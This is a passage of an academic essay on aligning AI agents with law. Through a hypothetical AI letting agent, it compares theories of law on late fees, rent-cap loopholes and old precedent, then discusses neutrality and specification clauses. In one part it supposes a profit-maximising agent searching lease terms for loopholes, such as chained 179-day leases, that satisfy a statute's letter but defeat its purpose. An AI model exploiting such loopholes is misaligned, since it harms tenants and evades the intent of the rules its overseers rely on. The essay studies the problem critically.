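Agreement of this kind is common because all these theories give legislatures and courts a large role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on interpretivism gives the example of someone who buys a mobile phone in London and finds a defect. The buyer has a right to a repair or replacement because the European Union adopted a directive and the UK Parliament adapted its legislation to it. Parliament could now take the right away. Positivists and interpretivists both accept this but disagree about why Parliament's actions have such effects, which a letting agent, human or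 artificial, seldom needs to know.

### A harsh fee that no court has considered

An AI agent is drafting a lease for a $1,200-a-month flat and could include a $300 late fee each time the rent arrives even an hour late. A statute forbids landlords to include "unconscionable" terms in a lease. No court in the state has ruled on a late fee.

For an exclusive positivist, the status of a late fee of a quarter of the rent is unsettled until a court rules, like that of an untested clause under the Uniform Commercial Code's section on unconscionable contracts. Lawyers' use of the word "unconscionable" does not settle whether it covers that fee. If they all used the word in a way that plainly covered a fee of ten times the rent, an exclusive positivist could call that larger fee forbidden, because uniform usage is a social fact.

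An inclusive positivist would first ask how the state's officials treat the word. If they treat it as referring to a real moral standard, and the fee violates that standard, the fee is already forbidden. If they treat it only as giving judges discretion, the inclusive positivist agrees with the exclusive positivist that the matter is unsettled.

An interpretivist would look at related decisions. Suppose courts in the state refuse to enforce contract penalties far above the loss a breach has caused, but enforce modest charges that cover a landlord's costs. The principle that people may recover their losses but may not profit from small breaches fits both sets of decisions, while the principle that parties may agree on any charge does not fit the decisions on penalties. The first principle is also easier to defend morally, and it rules out a $300 charge for a delay that cost the landlord a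 few cents. The interpretivist would therefore conclude that the fee is already forbidden, even though no court has considered it. A moral impact theorist would probably reach the same verdict by asking what landlords owe their tenants, given the statute and the decisions on penalties.

### A loophole in the rent cap

Another statute limits rent rises to 5 per cent a year for tenancies of six months or longer. It is evidently meant to let people stay in their homes without sudden increases. The agent could offer every tenant a lease of 179 days and raise the rent by 15 per cent at each renewal, so that the cap never applied. Everyone agrees that 179 days is less than six months. The state's courts have consistently followed the plain words of housing statutes, even when a landlord arranged his affairs to avoid them.

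An exclusive positivist would say that the short leases are permitted because of the courts' practice, not because positivists prefer literal readings. If the courts of a neighbouring state disregarded arrangements designed to evade a statute, an exclusive positivist would say that the cap applied to the same leases there. An inclusive positivist would agree about both states, unless officials had also adopted a moral test that the leases failed.

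An interpretivist would ask what justifies the courts' practice of following plain words. One answer is that people need fair notice of their duties, but this gives less protection to a landlord who read the rent cap to find a way round it. If the state's housing law is better justified as protecting settled tenants from sudden rises, the cap may cover a chain of short leases, in which case the 15 per cent rise would be unlawful.

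That verdict is only probable, because another interpretivist might say that so many decisions have followed the plain words that no principle against evasion could fit them. The theories can still conflict directly. If both were told to earn as much as possible within the law, an agent built on exclusive positivism would offer the short leases, while an agent that found the interpretivist argument convincing would not.

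### An old precedent

In 1911 the state's highest court held that when a tenant leaves early, the landlord may keep the flat empty and collect the rent for the rest of the lease. Courts in other states have since abandoned this rule, and legal scholars in the state have criticised it for decades. The state's highest court has never overruled it, and trial judges still reluctantly apply it. A tenant has now left with eight months remaining on the lease. The landlord has other vacancies, so the agent could put new applicants in those flats and bill the departed tenant for the full $9,600.

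For an exclusive positivist, widespread rejection of the decision by scholars and by judges elsewhere does not change the state's law. The decision remains law, and the bill is permitted, as long as the state's own judges treat unreversed decisions of their highest court as binding. If those judges stopped following such decisions, the official practice would have changed, and the 1911 rule could cease to be law without anyone overruling it. If half of them followed the rule and half did not, its status as law would be unsettled.

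An interpretivist thinks past decisions count because some principle gives them a role. One such principle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, might be that a government should treat like cases alike when it uses force against people. The 1911 decision fits badly with later decisions requiring other victims of a broken contract to take reasonable steps to limit their losses. An interpretivist could therefore dismiss it as a mistake and conclude that the tenant owes only the rent the landlord could not have replaced. Or she could instead conclude that it would be unfair to change the rule for a landlord and tenant who had relied on it when they signed. She would then agree with the positivist that the bill is permitted, but for a different reason.

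| Act | Exclusive positivism | Inclusive positivism | Interpretivism | Moral impact theory | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the heating | Forbidden by an enacted statute | Forbidden by an enacted statute | Forbidden by the principles that justify the statute and the law of fraud | Forbidden, given what the statute adds to the existing moral duty | Settled; same verdict for different reasons |
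| $300 late fee | Unsettled until a court rules | Forbidden if the statute sets a moral test that the fee fails; otherwise permitted or unsettled | Forbidden | Probably forbidden | Contested |
| 179-day leases | Permitted | Permitted, unless officials have adopted a moral test that the leases fail | Probably forbidden | Probably forbidden | Contested |
| Billing under the 1911 decision | Permitted while judges treat the decision as binding | Permitted on the same condition, unless an adopted moral test overrides it | Permitted if reliance on the decision matters more; forbidden if it counts as a mistake | Depends on what landlord and tenant owe each other after a century of the rule | Contested; same verdict for different reasons if reliance matters more |

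These verdicts are inferences from the theories, and people who hold the same theory could dispute some of them. The table omits Finnis, who would normally agree with the positivists about which norms are valid, and Holmes, whose theory can yield a different verdict for each court. A trial judge would enforce the 1911 rule, but the highest court might well overrule it. If law is only a forecast of what courts will do, the $9,600 bill may be lawful only against a tenant who cannot afford an appeal.

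### Why a gap is harder for an agent than for a judge

When a tenant challenges the late fee, a judge who is an exclusive positivist has a duty to decide the case. On Raz's view, she also has a legal power to settle it by moral judgement. She hears both sides and gives reasons that a higher court can review.

The agent has no such power. If its only instruction is to follow existing law, and exclusive positivism is true, it has no instruction about the fee. If the designer meant "avoid whatever the law forbids", the agent can include the fee, because nothing yet forbids it. If she meant "do only what the law clearly permits", the agent should leave it out. Both readings are consistent with following existing law, and exclusive positivism gives no reason to prefer either.

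Lawyers normally treat conduct that no legal norm addresses as permitted, so an agent that orders yellow paint for a hallway needs no further guidance. The late fee is harder because a statute applies to lease terms, but its key word does not settle whether the fee is allowed.

An agent will usually act even when its instructions don't settle a case. Caputo (2024) points out in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, citing Kundu and colleagues, that a model given a rule will interpret it according to its own sense of the words. That sense comes from training, and developers cannot readily inspect it. An agent with the word "unconscionable" in its specification may therefore apply a threshold for late fees that nobody chose.

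Courts gradually reduce the uncertainty in a rule by deciding cases. In Caputo's reading of Hart, each decision on a disputed phrase becomes a fixed point that people can compare new cases with. But this only works if disputes reach a court. The agent drafts the lease before any dispute exists, and many tenants would rather pay $300 than hire a lawyer. If 3,000 landlords used the same model, the fee could become normal across the state before any judge had considered it.

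Human landlords face the same gap, but they also have consciences and reputations, and nobody expects them to be guided by law alone. Arguably, an AI agent shouldn't be either. Kolt and colleagues think law will inevitably sometimes be "an incomplete guide for action". An agent with a further rule against exploiting tenants would leave out the fee. That solves the practical problem, but in the gaps the agent would be following its developer's moral views, and one reason for turning to law was to rely less on those.

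An agent built on interpretivism would have fewer gaps, since principles would usually supply an answer where statutes and cases did not. But it would have to find that answer itself by weighing fit against moral justification, as Dworkin's Hercules does. In January 2026, Kolt and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet reason this way effectively, though they expected improvement. An agent might reason badly about the late fee, and its landlord would have no ruling to check the answer against.

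### What counts as a disagreement about the theory of law?

Most arguments about leases concern facts, such as when the boiler failed, or the meaning of a word, such as whether heating "works" if it warms only two of four rooms. These arguments are not about what makes something law.

The 179-day leases could also lead judges to disagree about how to interpret the statute. In a state without a settled practice, one judge might follow the statute's words and another its purpose, and both could be positivists. They would be disagreeing about the theory of law only if they accepted the same facts and the same reading of the words, but differed over whether the law already included a principle against evasion that nobody had enacted or announced. Judgments seldom make this clear, because a judge who relies on a statute's purpose does not usually explain whether she thinks she is finding law or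 making it.

The legal philosopher Leslie Green sets a demanding test for theoretical disagreement in *Are there any ‘theoretical disgreements’ about law?* (2016). There must be law on the point, and competent people must disagree about whether that law exists or what it requires. Green compares rules of recognition to the rules of grammar, which leave some sentences neither clearly grammatical nor clearly ungrammatical.

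On this test, an exclusive positivist would not count the late fee as a theoretical disagreement. She thinks there is no law yet on whether the fee is allowed, so two lawyers arguing about it have nothing to be right or wrong about. An interpretivist would count the same argument, because she thinks the law already contains an answer. A researcher who counts theoretical disagreements therefore risks assuming one of the theories when deciding what to count. She could avoid this by counting the acts on which the theories' verdicts differ, whatever the people involved believe they are arguing about.

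### How often do the theories diverge?

No published study seems to have made such a count, or to have directly measured how often people disagree about the law because they hold different theories of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dworkin thought such disagreements were routine. Leiter (2009), in *Explaining Theoretical Disagreement*, thought they were rare. The available evidence is about how often judges would decide the same case differently for any reason, which is a broader question.

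Many judges say that only about one case in ten is hard, but they have a motive to say so because they are reluctant to admit that they make law. Dissents are also an unreliable measure of how many cases are hard, since a judge on a busy panel may go along with colleagues to save time or keep the peace.

In *Measuring how much judges matter for case outcomes*, Copus and Hübert (2025) studied the assignment of cases to panels on the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Earlier researchers had mostly studied how judges' traits affect outcomes, and the usual statistical techniques miss some of the disagreement between judges. For example, if one judge favours tenants and rules against employees, while another does the reverse, their overall records could look the same although they would disagree in almost every case. Copus and Hübert used machine learning to detect more of this disagreement,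 and estimated that at least 38 per cent of cases could have come out differently solely because of the panel.

That share is large, and it is a minimum, so "what a court would decide" often gives a designer no single answer. But the estimate does not separate the reasons for the different outcomes. Two panels might read the same evidence differently, or disagree about how much deference a trial judge deserves, without disagreeing about what makes something law.

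*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) reports an experiment in which 31 American federal judges and 91 students at elite law schools decided the same detailed case. The experiment independently varied the relevant law and how sympathetic one of the people in the case was. The judges' decisions followed sympathy and showed no strong association with the law, while the students' decisions showed the opposite pattern. Only about eight judges saw each of the four versions of the case, so the result for judges needs repeating with a larger group. If the result holds up, some of the variation between panels may come from sympathy, which no theory of law treats as a ground of law. A developer who hired law students to label conduct as lawful or unlawful could then also get labels that differ systematically from what judges decide.

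### The selection effect

Cases that reach a court are also an unusual sample of legal questions. Suppose a tenant demands the return of a $4,000 deposit, and a trial would cost each side $1,000. She thinks she has a 90 per cent chance of winning, so she expects a trial to bring her $3,600 minus her $1,000 in costs, and she should accept any offer above $2,600. The landlord puts her chance at 85 per cent, so he expects a trial to cost him $3,400 plus his own $1,000, and he should be willing to pay up to $4,400 to avoid it. Both expect to do better by settling for an amount between $2,600 and $4,400 than by going to trial.

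Now suppose the law is less clear, and she puts her chance of winning at 80 per cent while he puts it at 20. She should refuse anything below $2,200, and he should refuse to pay more than $1,800. No settlement is acceptable to both, so they go to trial. On these assumptions, parties litigate when the gap between their estimates, multiplied by the amount at stake, exceeds their combined legal costs. Here the gap of 60 percentage points is worth $2,400, and the costs are $2,000.

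Large gaps of this kind are more likely when a dispute lies near the line between winning and losing. George Priest and Benjamin Klein concluded in 1984 that plaintiffs should win about half of litigated cases, however strict or lenient the legal standard is. If a legislature made it easier for tenants to recover deposits, landlords would settle the claims they could no longer win, and the claims left for trial would again be close ones. According to Schweizer's *Litigated Cases*, Lee and Klerman (2015) specified the conditions under which this prediction holds, and Klerman and Lee (2014) showed that in plausible circumstances the selection of close cases for trial is only partial. Trials therefore make the law look more uncertain than it is, but the size of this effect varies, so no single number can correct for it.

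The effect could still be very large. Suppose the letting agent makes 10,000 decisions in a year about repairs, deposits and rent. Tenants dispute 100 of them and five reach an appeal court, where the outcome of two would depend on which judges hear them. Those two would be 40 per cent of the appeals but 0.02 per cent of the decisions.

The legal theorist Frederick Schauer argued in the 1980s that scholars neglect easy cases for this reason. The American Constitution requires a president to be at least 35, and nobody brings a lawsuit to make a 25-year-old president, so the clause generates almost no case law and attracts little attention. In *The Trouble with Cases*, Schauer and Zeckhauser warn that lawmakers often act after a notorious event and write rules that suit that event better than ordinary cases. Someone who wrote an AI agent's specification with *Riggs v. Palmer* in mind could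 make the same mistake. A test of law-following drawn from reported appeals would also contain far more contested questions than the agent would meet in ordinary work.

The law can be unsettled even when no one goes to court. A tenant may pay the $300 fee because she does not know about the statute, cannot afford a lawyer or needs a reference from the landlord. Her payment does not show that the law is clear, and court records will not include her case. The law could therefore be unclear for a larger share of undisputed acts than the selection argument suggests.

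The agent's goal also affects how often it meets contested questions. An agent told to earn as much as possible within the law has a reason to search thousands of possible lease terms for profitable ones that no norm clearly forbids, such as a length of 179 days. It could therefore meet contested questions much more often than an ordinary landlord, who uses a standard lease and rarely thinks about loopholes. A designer could estimate how often the agent does by sampling terms it had drafted and asking lawyers to work out whether each term is lawful under each theory, holding the facts and the local courts' method of interpretation fixed.

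## What does neutrality mean here, and what is the case for it?

Kolt and colleagues decline to take a side in the philosophical disagreement about what makes something law. In the introduction to their survey, they write that they "deliberately take an ecumenical approach to law and fundamental legal questions". They draw on conflicting theorists, including Hart, Dworkin and Raz, and say they will not try to resolve the tensions between them because they want to build broad consensus around legal alignment.

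They do not supply a procedure for cases where the theories conflict. They come closest when they list, as an open question, how legal alignment can cope with law that is ambiguous, inconsistent and contested. They answer that legal systems contain partial remedies: secondary rules, reasoning from precedent, and canons of construction (standard maxims for reading legal texts). They add that AI tools for estimating a word's ordinary meaning might help. These remedies suit doubts about a text or a line of cases, but they do not help with the letting agent's $300 late fee, where positivists and interpretivists can agree about the texts and the cases and still reach different verdicts.

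### Three things neutrality could mean

Suppose the letting agent's designer writes the instruction "Leave out of a lease any term that a statute or a reported decision clearly forbids." She says it is neutral between theories of law. She might mean that she asserts no theory in it, that her reasons for it depend on no theory, or that its effects favour no theory.

The instruction is neutral in what it asserts, since it does not mention theories of law. Whether it is neutral in its justification depends on why she chose it. If her reason is that only enacted and decided norms are law, she is relying on positivism. If her reason is that landlords and tenants can check the agent's work by looking up statutes and decisions, she is not relying on any theory, and an interpretivist could accept the instruction. But it is not neutral in its effects. The agent will be free to include the late fee,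 which no statute or decision clearly forbids, and if it does, an interpretivist will think it has broken the law.

Governments face a similar problem with religion. A law that closes shops on Sundays burdens a shopkeeper whose Sabbath is Saturday, even if the law does not mention religion and its supporters want only a common day of rest.

In their survey, Kolt and colleagues claim only neutrality of assertion. They say they will leave a philosophical dispute alone in their own paper, and they make no promise about how a specification would treat the late fee. Their main argument for legal alignment is that law in democracies comes from public and accountable processes, while companies write their specifications largely in private. Positivists and interpretivists can both accept this argument, so it comes close to neutrality of justification, although Kolt and colleagues do not claim this.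 An interpretivist might still find the argument incomplete, because it supports obeying statutes more clearly than obeying a principle that no institution has adopted.

A designer can easily avoid asserting a theory of law, but she cannot match every theory's verdict where the verdicts conflict. The harder and more useful task is to justify a specification with reasons that people can accept whatever theory they hold. The arguments for neutrality are mostly about whether she can do this and why she should try.

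### Agreement on results

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein offers the best-known account of how people can make law together without agreeing on its foundations. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, argues that judges who disagree about basic values decide cases by reaching incompletely theorized agreements, in which they accept a result and a narrow reason for it without agreeing on a deeper theory. For example, people can support a statute protecting endangered species because they believe in duties to nature, want stable ecosystems, or think an obscure plant might yield a medicine. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, adds that when people disagree about an abstract question, they move to a more particular one.

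One of his examples is the United States Sentencing Commission, which wrote guidelines for punishing federal crimes. Some people urged its seven members to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others urged it to choose the sentences that would best deter crime, but no evidence linked small differences in punishment to differences in crime. The commission gave up on both theories and based its guidelines mainly on the average sentences that judges had imposed, giving narrow reasons for particular departures from those averages. Stephen Breyer, a member who later joined the Supreme Court, explained that there were good arguments "all over the place pointing in opposite directions".

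People writing a specification for the letting agent could likewise agree that it should never charge a late fee above the landlord's likely costs. An interpretivist could support this rule because she thinks the law already forbids larger fees. A positivist could support it because a court would probably refuse to enforce larger fees, or because she dislikes exploiting tenants. Similarly, Kolt and colleagues leave open whether an unjust law can be law at all, but conclude that a robustly aligned system will not comply with laws supporting slavery.

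Sunstein lists seven advantages of such agreements, and some apply to AI better than others. The clearest is that people who cannot agree on a theory can still get the work done. Another is that those who lose an argument "lose a decision, but not the world", in Sunstein's words, because nobody has ruled their theory out. An interpretivist who lost the argument about one type of lease could keep contributing to the specification. Sunstein also recommends narrow reasoning to people with limited time. Time is less of a constraint for a system that can read a thousand cases in an afternoon, but it still limits the people who check its work.

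His argument about democratic authority may apply even more strongly to AI companies than to courts. He thinks legislatures may properly act on large theories of justice, but judges should usually avoid them, partly because judges lack a democratic mandate. AI developers also lack that mandate, and they do not have a judge's legal authority to settle disputes. A developer who built a contested theory of law into a widely used agent would be deciding a question for many people when no public body had asked it to.

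Legal alignment would have to extend Sunstein's argument, because his examples of large theories are mostly moral ones, such as utilitarianism and Kantianism, and he does not apply the argument to the choice between positivism and interpretivism. His own position may not be neutral between those two, since *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) describes it as a positivist account of law and contrasts it with Dworkin's. Dworkin replied to Sunstein in a 1997 article, "In Praise of Theory", arguing that a lawyer can never be sure a narrow reason will be enough, because someone may challenge it on grounds that only a more general principle can answer. A designer could still use Sunstein's technique for reaching agreement without accepting his account of how law works, much as a positivist and an interpretivist can both use a list of past cases.

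Sunstein acknowledges that the technique has limits. People can agree on something unjust, and he points out that the Sentencing Commission may have carried old prejudices into its guidelines by copying past sentences. Sometimes people also find no narrow reason that everyone accepts. If the designers cannot agree on whether the agent may offer 179-day leases to avoid the rent cap, moving to particulars will not help, because they already agree on the particulars. Sunstein advises becoming more theoretical only when a case requires it, so his method reduces the need for theory without removing it.

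He also distinguishes agreement on particular results from agreement on a general formula. American legislators have often agreed that safety rules should be "feasible" or "reasonable" and left officials to work out what that meant. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, considers agreements on abstract phrases crucial to making constitutions, and agreements on particular doctrines and practices crucial to living under them. "AI systems should comply with the law" is such an abstract phrase. Many people can support it, but an annotator still has to decide for herself how to label the late fee, even though she may have had no part in the agreement.

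### Agreement on principles

The political philosopher John Rawls was more interested in agreement on general principles. He asked how citizens with different religions and moral outlooks could support the same basic constitution. His answer was an overlapping consensus, in which each citizen accepts the same principles for reasons drawn from their own outlook. For example, Catholics might accept Rawls's principles of justice because of their natural law tradition, while secular humanists might accept the same or similar principles for other reasons (Legal Theory Lexicon, 2004). According to Sunstein, Rawls wants people to agree on abstract questions even when they disagree about particular ones, whereas Sunstein himself seeks agreement on particular questions among people who disagree about abstract ones.

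The consensus that Kolt and colleagues want resembles Rawls's more than Sunstein's, because it concerns a general aim, that AI agents follow the law. People with different theories of law could share this aim without giving up their theories. A positivist could support it because public rules let people plan their lives and settle disputes. An interpretivist could support it because a community should treat all its members according to the same principles, and a follower of Finnis could support it because law coordinates people for the common good.

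But the parallel is incomplete. In Rawls's example, the Catholic and the humanist accept much the same principles for different reasons. A positivist and an interpretivist who both accept that AI agents should follow the law may be accepting different things, because they disagree about what the law includes. Both want the agent to tell the truth about the boiler, but they may find, when they consider the 179-day leases, that they never had the same rule in mind. Citizens who share a principle of free speech also disagree about how to apply it, but they can usually wait for a court to decide, whereas the agent has to act before any court has heard the matter.

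Rawls wanted consensus because he thought a state that uses force against its citizens should be able to justify its constitution to people of every reasonable faith. Few people are as committed to a theory of law as they are to a religion, and a tenant is unlikely to object because her landlord's AI agent follows Raz's positivism. She might object more strongly if the agent used moral views she rejected to decide what she owed. Rawls's concern is therefore a stronger argument against building in the moral judgements that interpretivism calls for than against building in a theory of law as such. This makes it an awkward argument for neutrality, since a positivist could use it to argue for positivism.

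### Following the law without a theory of it

Most people who follow the law have never thought about what makes it law. Sunstein thinks this is no defect in their knowledge. A person can know that hot air rises without knowing why, and a judge can know that the American Constitution generally bans discrimination against women without much of a theory of why.

Lawyers extend this knowledge to new cases by analogy. In one of Sunstein's examples, a lawyer knows that an employer may not fire a worker for agreeing to serve on a jury, and asks whether an employer may fire a worker for refusing to commit perjury. She looks for a modest principle that explains the settled case, such as that employers may not make workers break the law, and finds that it also covers the new one. Any two cases are alike in some ways and different in others, so she needs this principle to tell which similarities matter.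 She does not need a general theory of labour markets or a theory of law.

A developer could use the same knowledge to train an AI system, by having lawyers label the conduct they feel sure about. This is probably the best practical argument for neutrality, because it covers most of what an agent does. The developer need only assume that firm agreement among competent lawyers is good evidence of what the law is, and all the main theories can accept that. Exclusive positivists would say the lawyers are reporting what officials do, while interpretivists would say the lawyers' settled convictions are part of the practice that any interpretation has to fit.

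Evidence can still mislead, and interpretivists already have to accept that a whole legal community can be wrong about its law. On his blog, Leiter Reports (2013), Leiter goes further. He objects that, on Dworkin's theory, possibly nobody knows what the law of the United States is, because possibly nobody has worked out the best justification of its legal history. He takes this as a reason to reject the theory. An interpretivist can answer that people often know what a justification implies without having worked it out, and that any plausible justification would share many of the same implications. But she would still want a specification to leave room for correcting lawyers' shared convictions.

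The argument also weakens when lawyers would give different advice, as they might over the 179-day leases, because a developer can then no longer rely on what lawyers know. Other disagreements need not matter to her. Two lawyers could conclude from the decisions on contract penalties that the late fee should not stand, but disagree about whether the law forbade it all along. If she wants to know only whether the agent should charge the fee, both would advise against it.

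### Cooperation among researchers and countries

Legal alignment needs lawyers, computer scientists and others to work together, and the survey has 17 authors from several disciplines. If they had required every collaborator to accept exclusive positivism, they would have lost Dworkin's followers and gained little, because most of the research they propose does not depend on a theory of law. A researcher can test whether an agent makes fraudulent claims in advertisements, and a regulator can require companies to disclose their specifications, without deciding between Raz and Dworkin. Kolt and colleagues hope for broad consensus on the need for more research into legal alignment, and their ecumenical approach serves that modest aim well.

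Countries that cooperate must also decide whose law an AI system should follow. Kolt and colleagues observe that designers might look to the law of the place where the system operates, where its servers are, or where its developer, its user or the people it affects are located. They suggest starting from the existing rules on conflict of laws, which courts use to decide which country's law governs a case. Courts do this without a shared theory of law. An English judge who has to apply French law normally hears from experts on French law and does not ask which theory of law they hold. An international group writing a test of law-following could similarly have lawyers in each country label the conduct that occurs there.

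Researchers who need to cooperate have good reason not to require everyone who joins the project to accept the same theory of law. But they may still need a theory to finish the project. When they write an answer key together, they may find that a few of the answers depend on which theory they adopt, and have to return to a question they had agreed to set aside.

### Is the dispute worth settling?

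Some philosophers leave the dispute alone for the more radical reason that they doubt it matters. Watson quotes David Enoch, who says of general jurisprudence, the study of what law is wherever it exists, "if there is a point, I'm missing it". In "The End of Jurisprudence" (2015), Scott Hershovitz urged legal philosophers to "drop the metaphysics" and turn to morals. On this view, they can ask how statutes and judgments change what people owe one another without asking what makes a norm part of the law. Watson also cites Lewis Kornhauser's "Doing without the Concept of Law" and an article by Hillary Nye as defences of eliminativism, the view that legal philosophy should stop treating "the law" as a thing whose nature needs explaining.

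If the eliminativists are right, a designer could try to leave the word "law" out of her specification. She might tell the agent to do whatever the landlord morally owes his tenants in light of the state's statutes and court decisions. That instruction is clear, but it requires the agent to reason morally about every lease, and many people turned to law hoping to avoid that. It is also much the same instruction as "follow the law" would be if Greenberg's moral impact theory were true. She might instead tell the agent to follow a list of statutes and decisions, but then it would have no guidance where they did not settle the matter. Even without the word "law", she has to choose between instructions that treat the late fee differently.

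Watson gives an example that suggests a further reason to keep the concept. He imagines a tax so harsh on the poor that it creates no moral duty except to petition for reform. If legal duties were just moral duties, the law would not require anyone to pay it. But someone using an AI system to prepare her tax return would still want to know what the statute required and what a court would enforce, even if she thought the tax was wrong. A concept of legal duty separate from moral duty lets the system tell her this.

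A milder form of scepticism holds that the dispute is partly about words. Watson notes, in reconstructing Hershovitz's argument, that people use "law" to refer to different sets of norms. One way to test this is to describe a case without the word and see what disagreement remains. Suppose a tenant paid a $300 fee five times before a court first refused to enforce such a fee, and she now wants her $1,500 back. An interpretivist says that the law always forbade the fee, and a positivist says that it did not until the court ruled. But both might agree that the fee was unfair, that the landlord had fair warning from the statute and that the court should order him to repay her. If so, they disagree about little except how to use a word. If the positivist instead thinks it unfair to make the landlord repay money that he was entitled to collect at the time, they disagree about who should have the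 $1,500, and choosing different words would not settle that.

The most persuasive version of the sceptical argument is that the theories differ but the difference affects few decisions. Leiter complains on his blog that Dworkin always confused what the law is with how courts should decide cases. Positivists could often accept Dworkin's answer about what courts should do, so positivist and Dworkinian judges might both refuse to enforce the late fee. Designers could similarly agree on what an agent should do, which is mainly what they need to know.

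How much this helps depends on how they write the agent's instructions. If they add a separate instruction to treat tenants fairly, the agent can often act without settling what the law is. If they tell it only to earn as much as it can within the law, its decision about the 179-day leases depends directly on whether those leases are lawful.

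## How can a specification pick out legal norms without saying what makes them law?

A designer who sets aside theories of law still has to write a clause that points her AI agent to the law. A landlord who tells a new employee to "keep it legal" expects him to know where to find the law. AI developers have written clauses almost as short as that instruction.

### What developers write now

OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec requires models to comply with applicable laws. O'Keefe and colleagues quote its explanation of this rule, which bans "illegal activity", including producing illegal content and directly taking illegal actions. The explanation doesn't help a model determine whether, for example, a late fee is illegal.

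The October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) explains why the company cares about law. One of its three goals is to keep OpenAI's "license to operate" by protecting it from legal and reputational harm. A model that adopted this goal would treat illegality as a risk to its principal, much as an AI henchman does. But according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the goals guide the company and are not direct instructions to the model. Models should instead follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users.

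Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude included an instruction to choose the response "least associated with planning or engaging in any illegal, fraudulent, or manipulative activity". Someone comparing two advertisements under this instruction rarely has to decide whether the worse one is illegal or merely manipulative, since both count against it. But a comparison can't be used to assess a single act, and if both advertisements are illegal, the instruction still selects one. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 lists the rule of law among many values for Claude to weigh. It also tells Claude not to help a business act illegally against its own users, for example by breaking consumer protection law.

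All these clauses rely on the model to judge what is illegal. Kolt and colleagues offer a more detailed plan, a table of five decisions for anyone aligning a system with legal rules. The right-hand column below applies each decision to an AI agent that manages flats for a landlord.

| Decision | Options in Kolt and colleagues' table | For a letting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | Where the system operates or its servers are; where the developer, deployer or user is | The state where the flats are, even if the landlord lives abroad |
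| Areas of law | Private law, such as agency, tort and property; public law, such as criminal, constitutional and international law | Housing, contract and discrimination law first |
| Method of interpretation | Textualism, originalism or formalism; purposivism or intentionalism | Whether a rent cap covers a chain of 179-day leases |
| Level of assurance | Probabilistic specifications; formal guarantees | How likely a term must be to break the law before the agent leaves it out |
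| Means of enforcement | Technical interventions; legal sanctions | A filter that blocks some lease terms, or a fine for the landlord |

A designer could fill in every row and still not know whether the agent may charge a $300 late fee that no court has considered. The missing clause must tell the agent what to do in such cases, and it can take at least five forms.

### A list of rules or sources

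> Comply with the statutes on the attached list, as amended, and with the published decisions of the state's appeal courts. Treat nothing else as law.

Cullen O'Keefe's first, informal definition of a law-following AI was a system that complies with a defined set of rules made by people. Under this definition, it mattered little whether a legislature had enacted the rules, because people can make almost any rule binding by contract. Someone drafting such a set can include a trade association's code without claiming that the code is law, and can leave out minor laws.

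To apply the clause, the agent looks up the relevant entries before it drafts a lease, and a tenant who doubts its answer can read the same entries. Kolt and colleagues suggest regularly updated databases of each jurisdiction's law that a system can consult as it works. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that AI models can now read statutes in ordinary language, whereas many earlier scholars imagined programmers translating a few rules into code.

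The list needs the words "as amended", because without them the agent would keep following a statute after the legislature had repealed it. But the agent then has to recognise what counts as an amendment. Suppose the governor announces by decree that he has suspended the rent cap, and the legislature replies that he has no such power. The agent needs to know which of them can change the list, which is the kind of question that Hart's rule of recognition answers.

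The last sentence of the clause is also awkward. If the designer keeps it, she excludes every principle that no institution has announced, and an interpretivist will say she has left out part of the law. If she deletes it, the list becomes a set of examples, and the agent has to work out what else belongs with them. Either way, the list does not clarify words like "unconscionable".

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, makes the related objection that law-following AI leaves open whether systems should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. An agent trained on the letter may find the nearest strategy that satisfies the wording but defeats the purpose, as the 179-day leases do. Following the spirit requires moral or social judgement, so in her view aligning an agent with law in this way amounts to aligning it with values.

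The warning about the letter of the law is sound for any agent told to earn as much as it can, but the claim about the spirit is too strong. A legislature often records its purpose in capping rents in a preamble or committee report, and an agent can find it there without judging whether rent caps are just. The agent needs values of its own mainly when the record doesn't state a purpose or the statute had conflicting purposes.

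### What a court would hold

> Treat an act as unlawful if the state's highest court would probably hold it unlawful, knowing all the facts and having heard lawful argument from both sides.

Under this clause, the agent reads the court's decisions on contract penalties and estimates, say, an 80 per cent chance that the court would refuse to enforce the late fee, so it leaves the fee out. A positivist can accept this estimate as a forecast of how the court will fill a gap in the law, while an interpretivist can accept it as a forecast of what the court will find the law already requires. The agent can therefore follow the clause even where the theories disagree about whether any law exists yet.

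O'Keefe and colleagues compare this method with letting an agent rely on its own considered judgement of the law. They worry that such an agent might act on radically unorthodox conclusions, which could threaten the stability of the legal order. Prediction instead ties the agent's conduct to people with authority to settle disputes.

American federal courts already make similar predictions. When they apply state law and the state's own decisions are inconclusive, they make an "Erie guess", named after a 1938 case, about how the state's highest court would rule. A federal judge may not base that guess on the belief that a swing vote on the state court is easy to bribe. O'Keefe and colleagues would restrict an agent's predictions in the same way, so that the agent could not count on hiding evidence, lying under oath or persuading a president to issue a pardon.

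The designer has to decide how far to idealise the court. If the agent predicts what actual judges would hold, it will copy their mistakes. If the clause instead refers to what they would *correctly* hold, the agent needs an account of correctness, and positivists and interpretivists disagree about that. The sample clause idealises the evidence and the procedure but leaves the judges' legal reasoning as it is. This is probably the best compromise, though the agent will sometimes follow a ruling that the designer thinks is wrong in law.

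O'Keefe and colleagues note that many rules binding the American executive branch will never reach a court, so an agent working there would have little basis for predicting how a court would rule. The president can also issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require government agents to refuse an order that rests on such an interpretation.

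Prediction could also give individual judges more power. If one trial judge could change the interpretation that every law-following agent used, her legal philosophy would immediately affect millions of transactions. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending disputes about the law governing such agents to a panel of trial judges chosen at random from around the country. They borrow the idea from the three-judge panels that hear certain American election cases.

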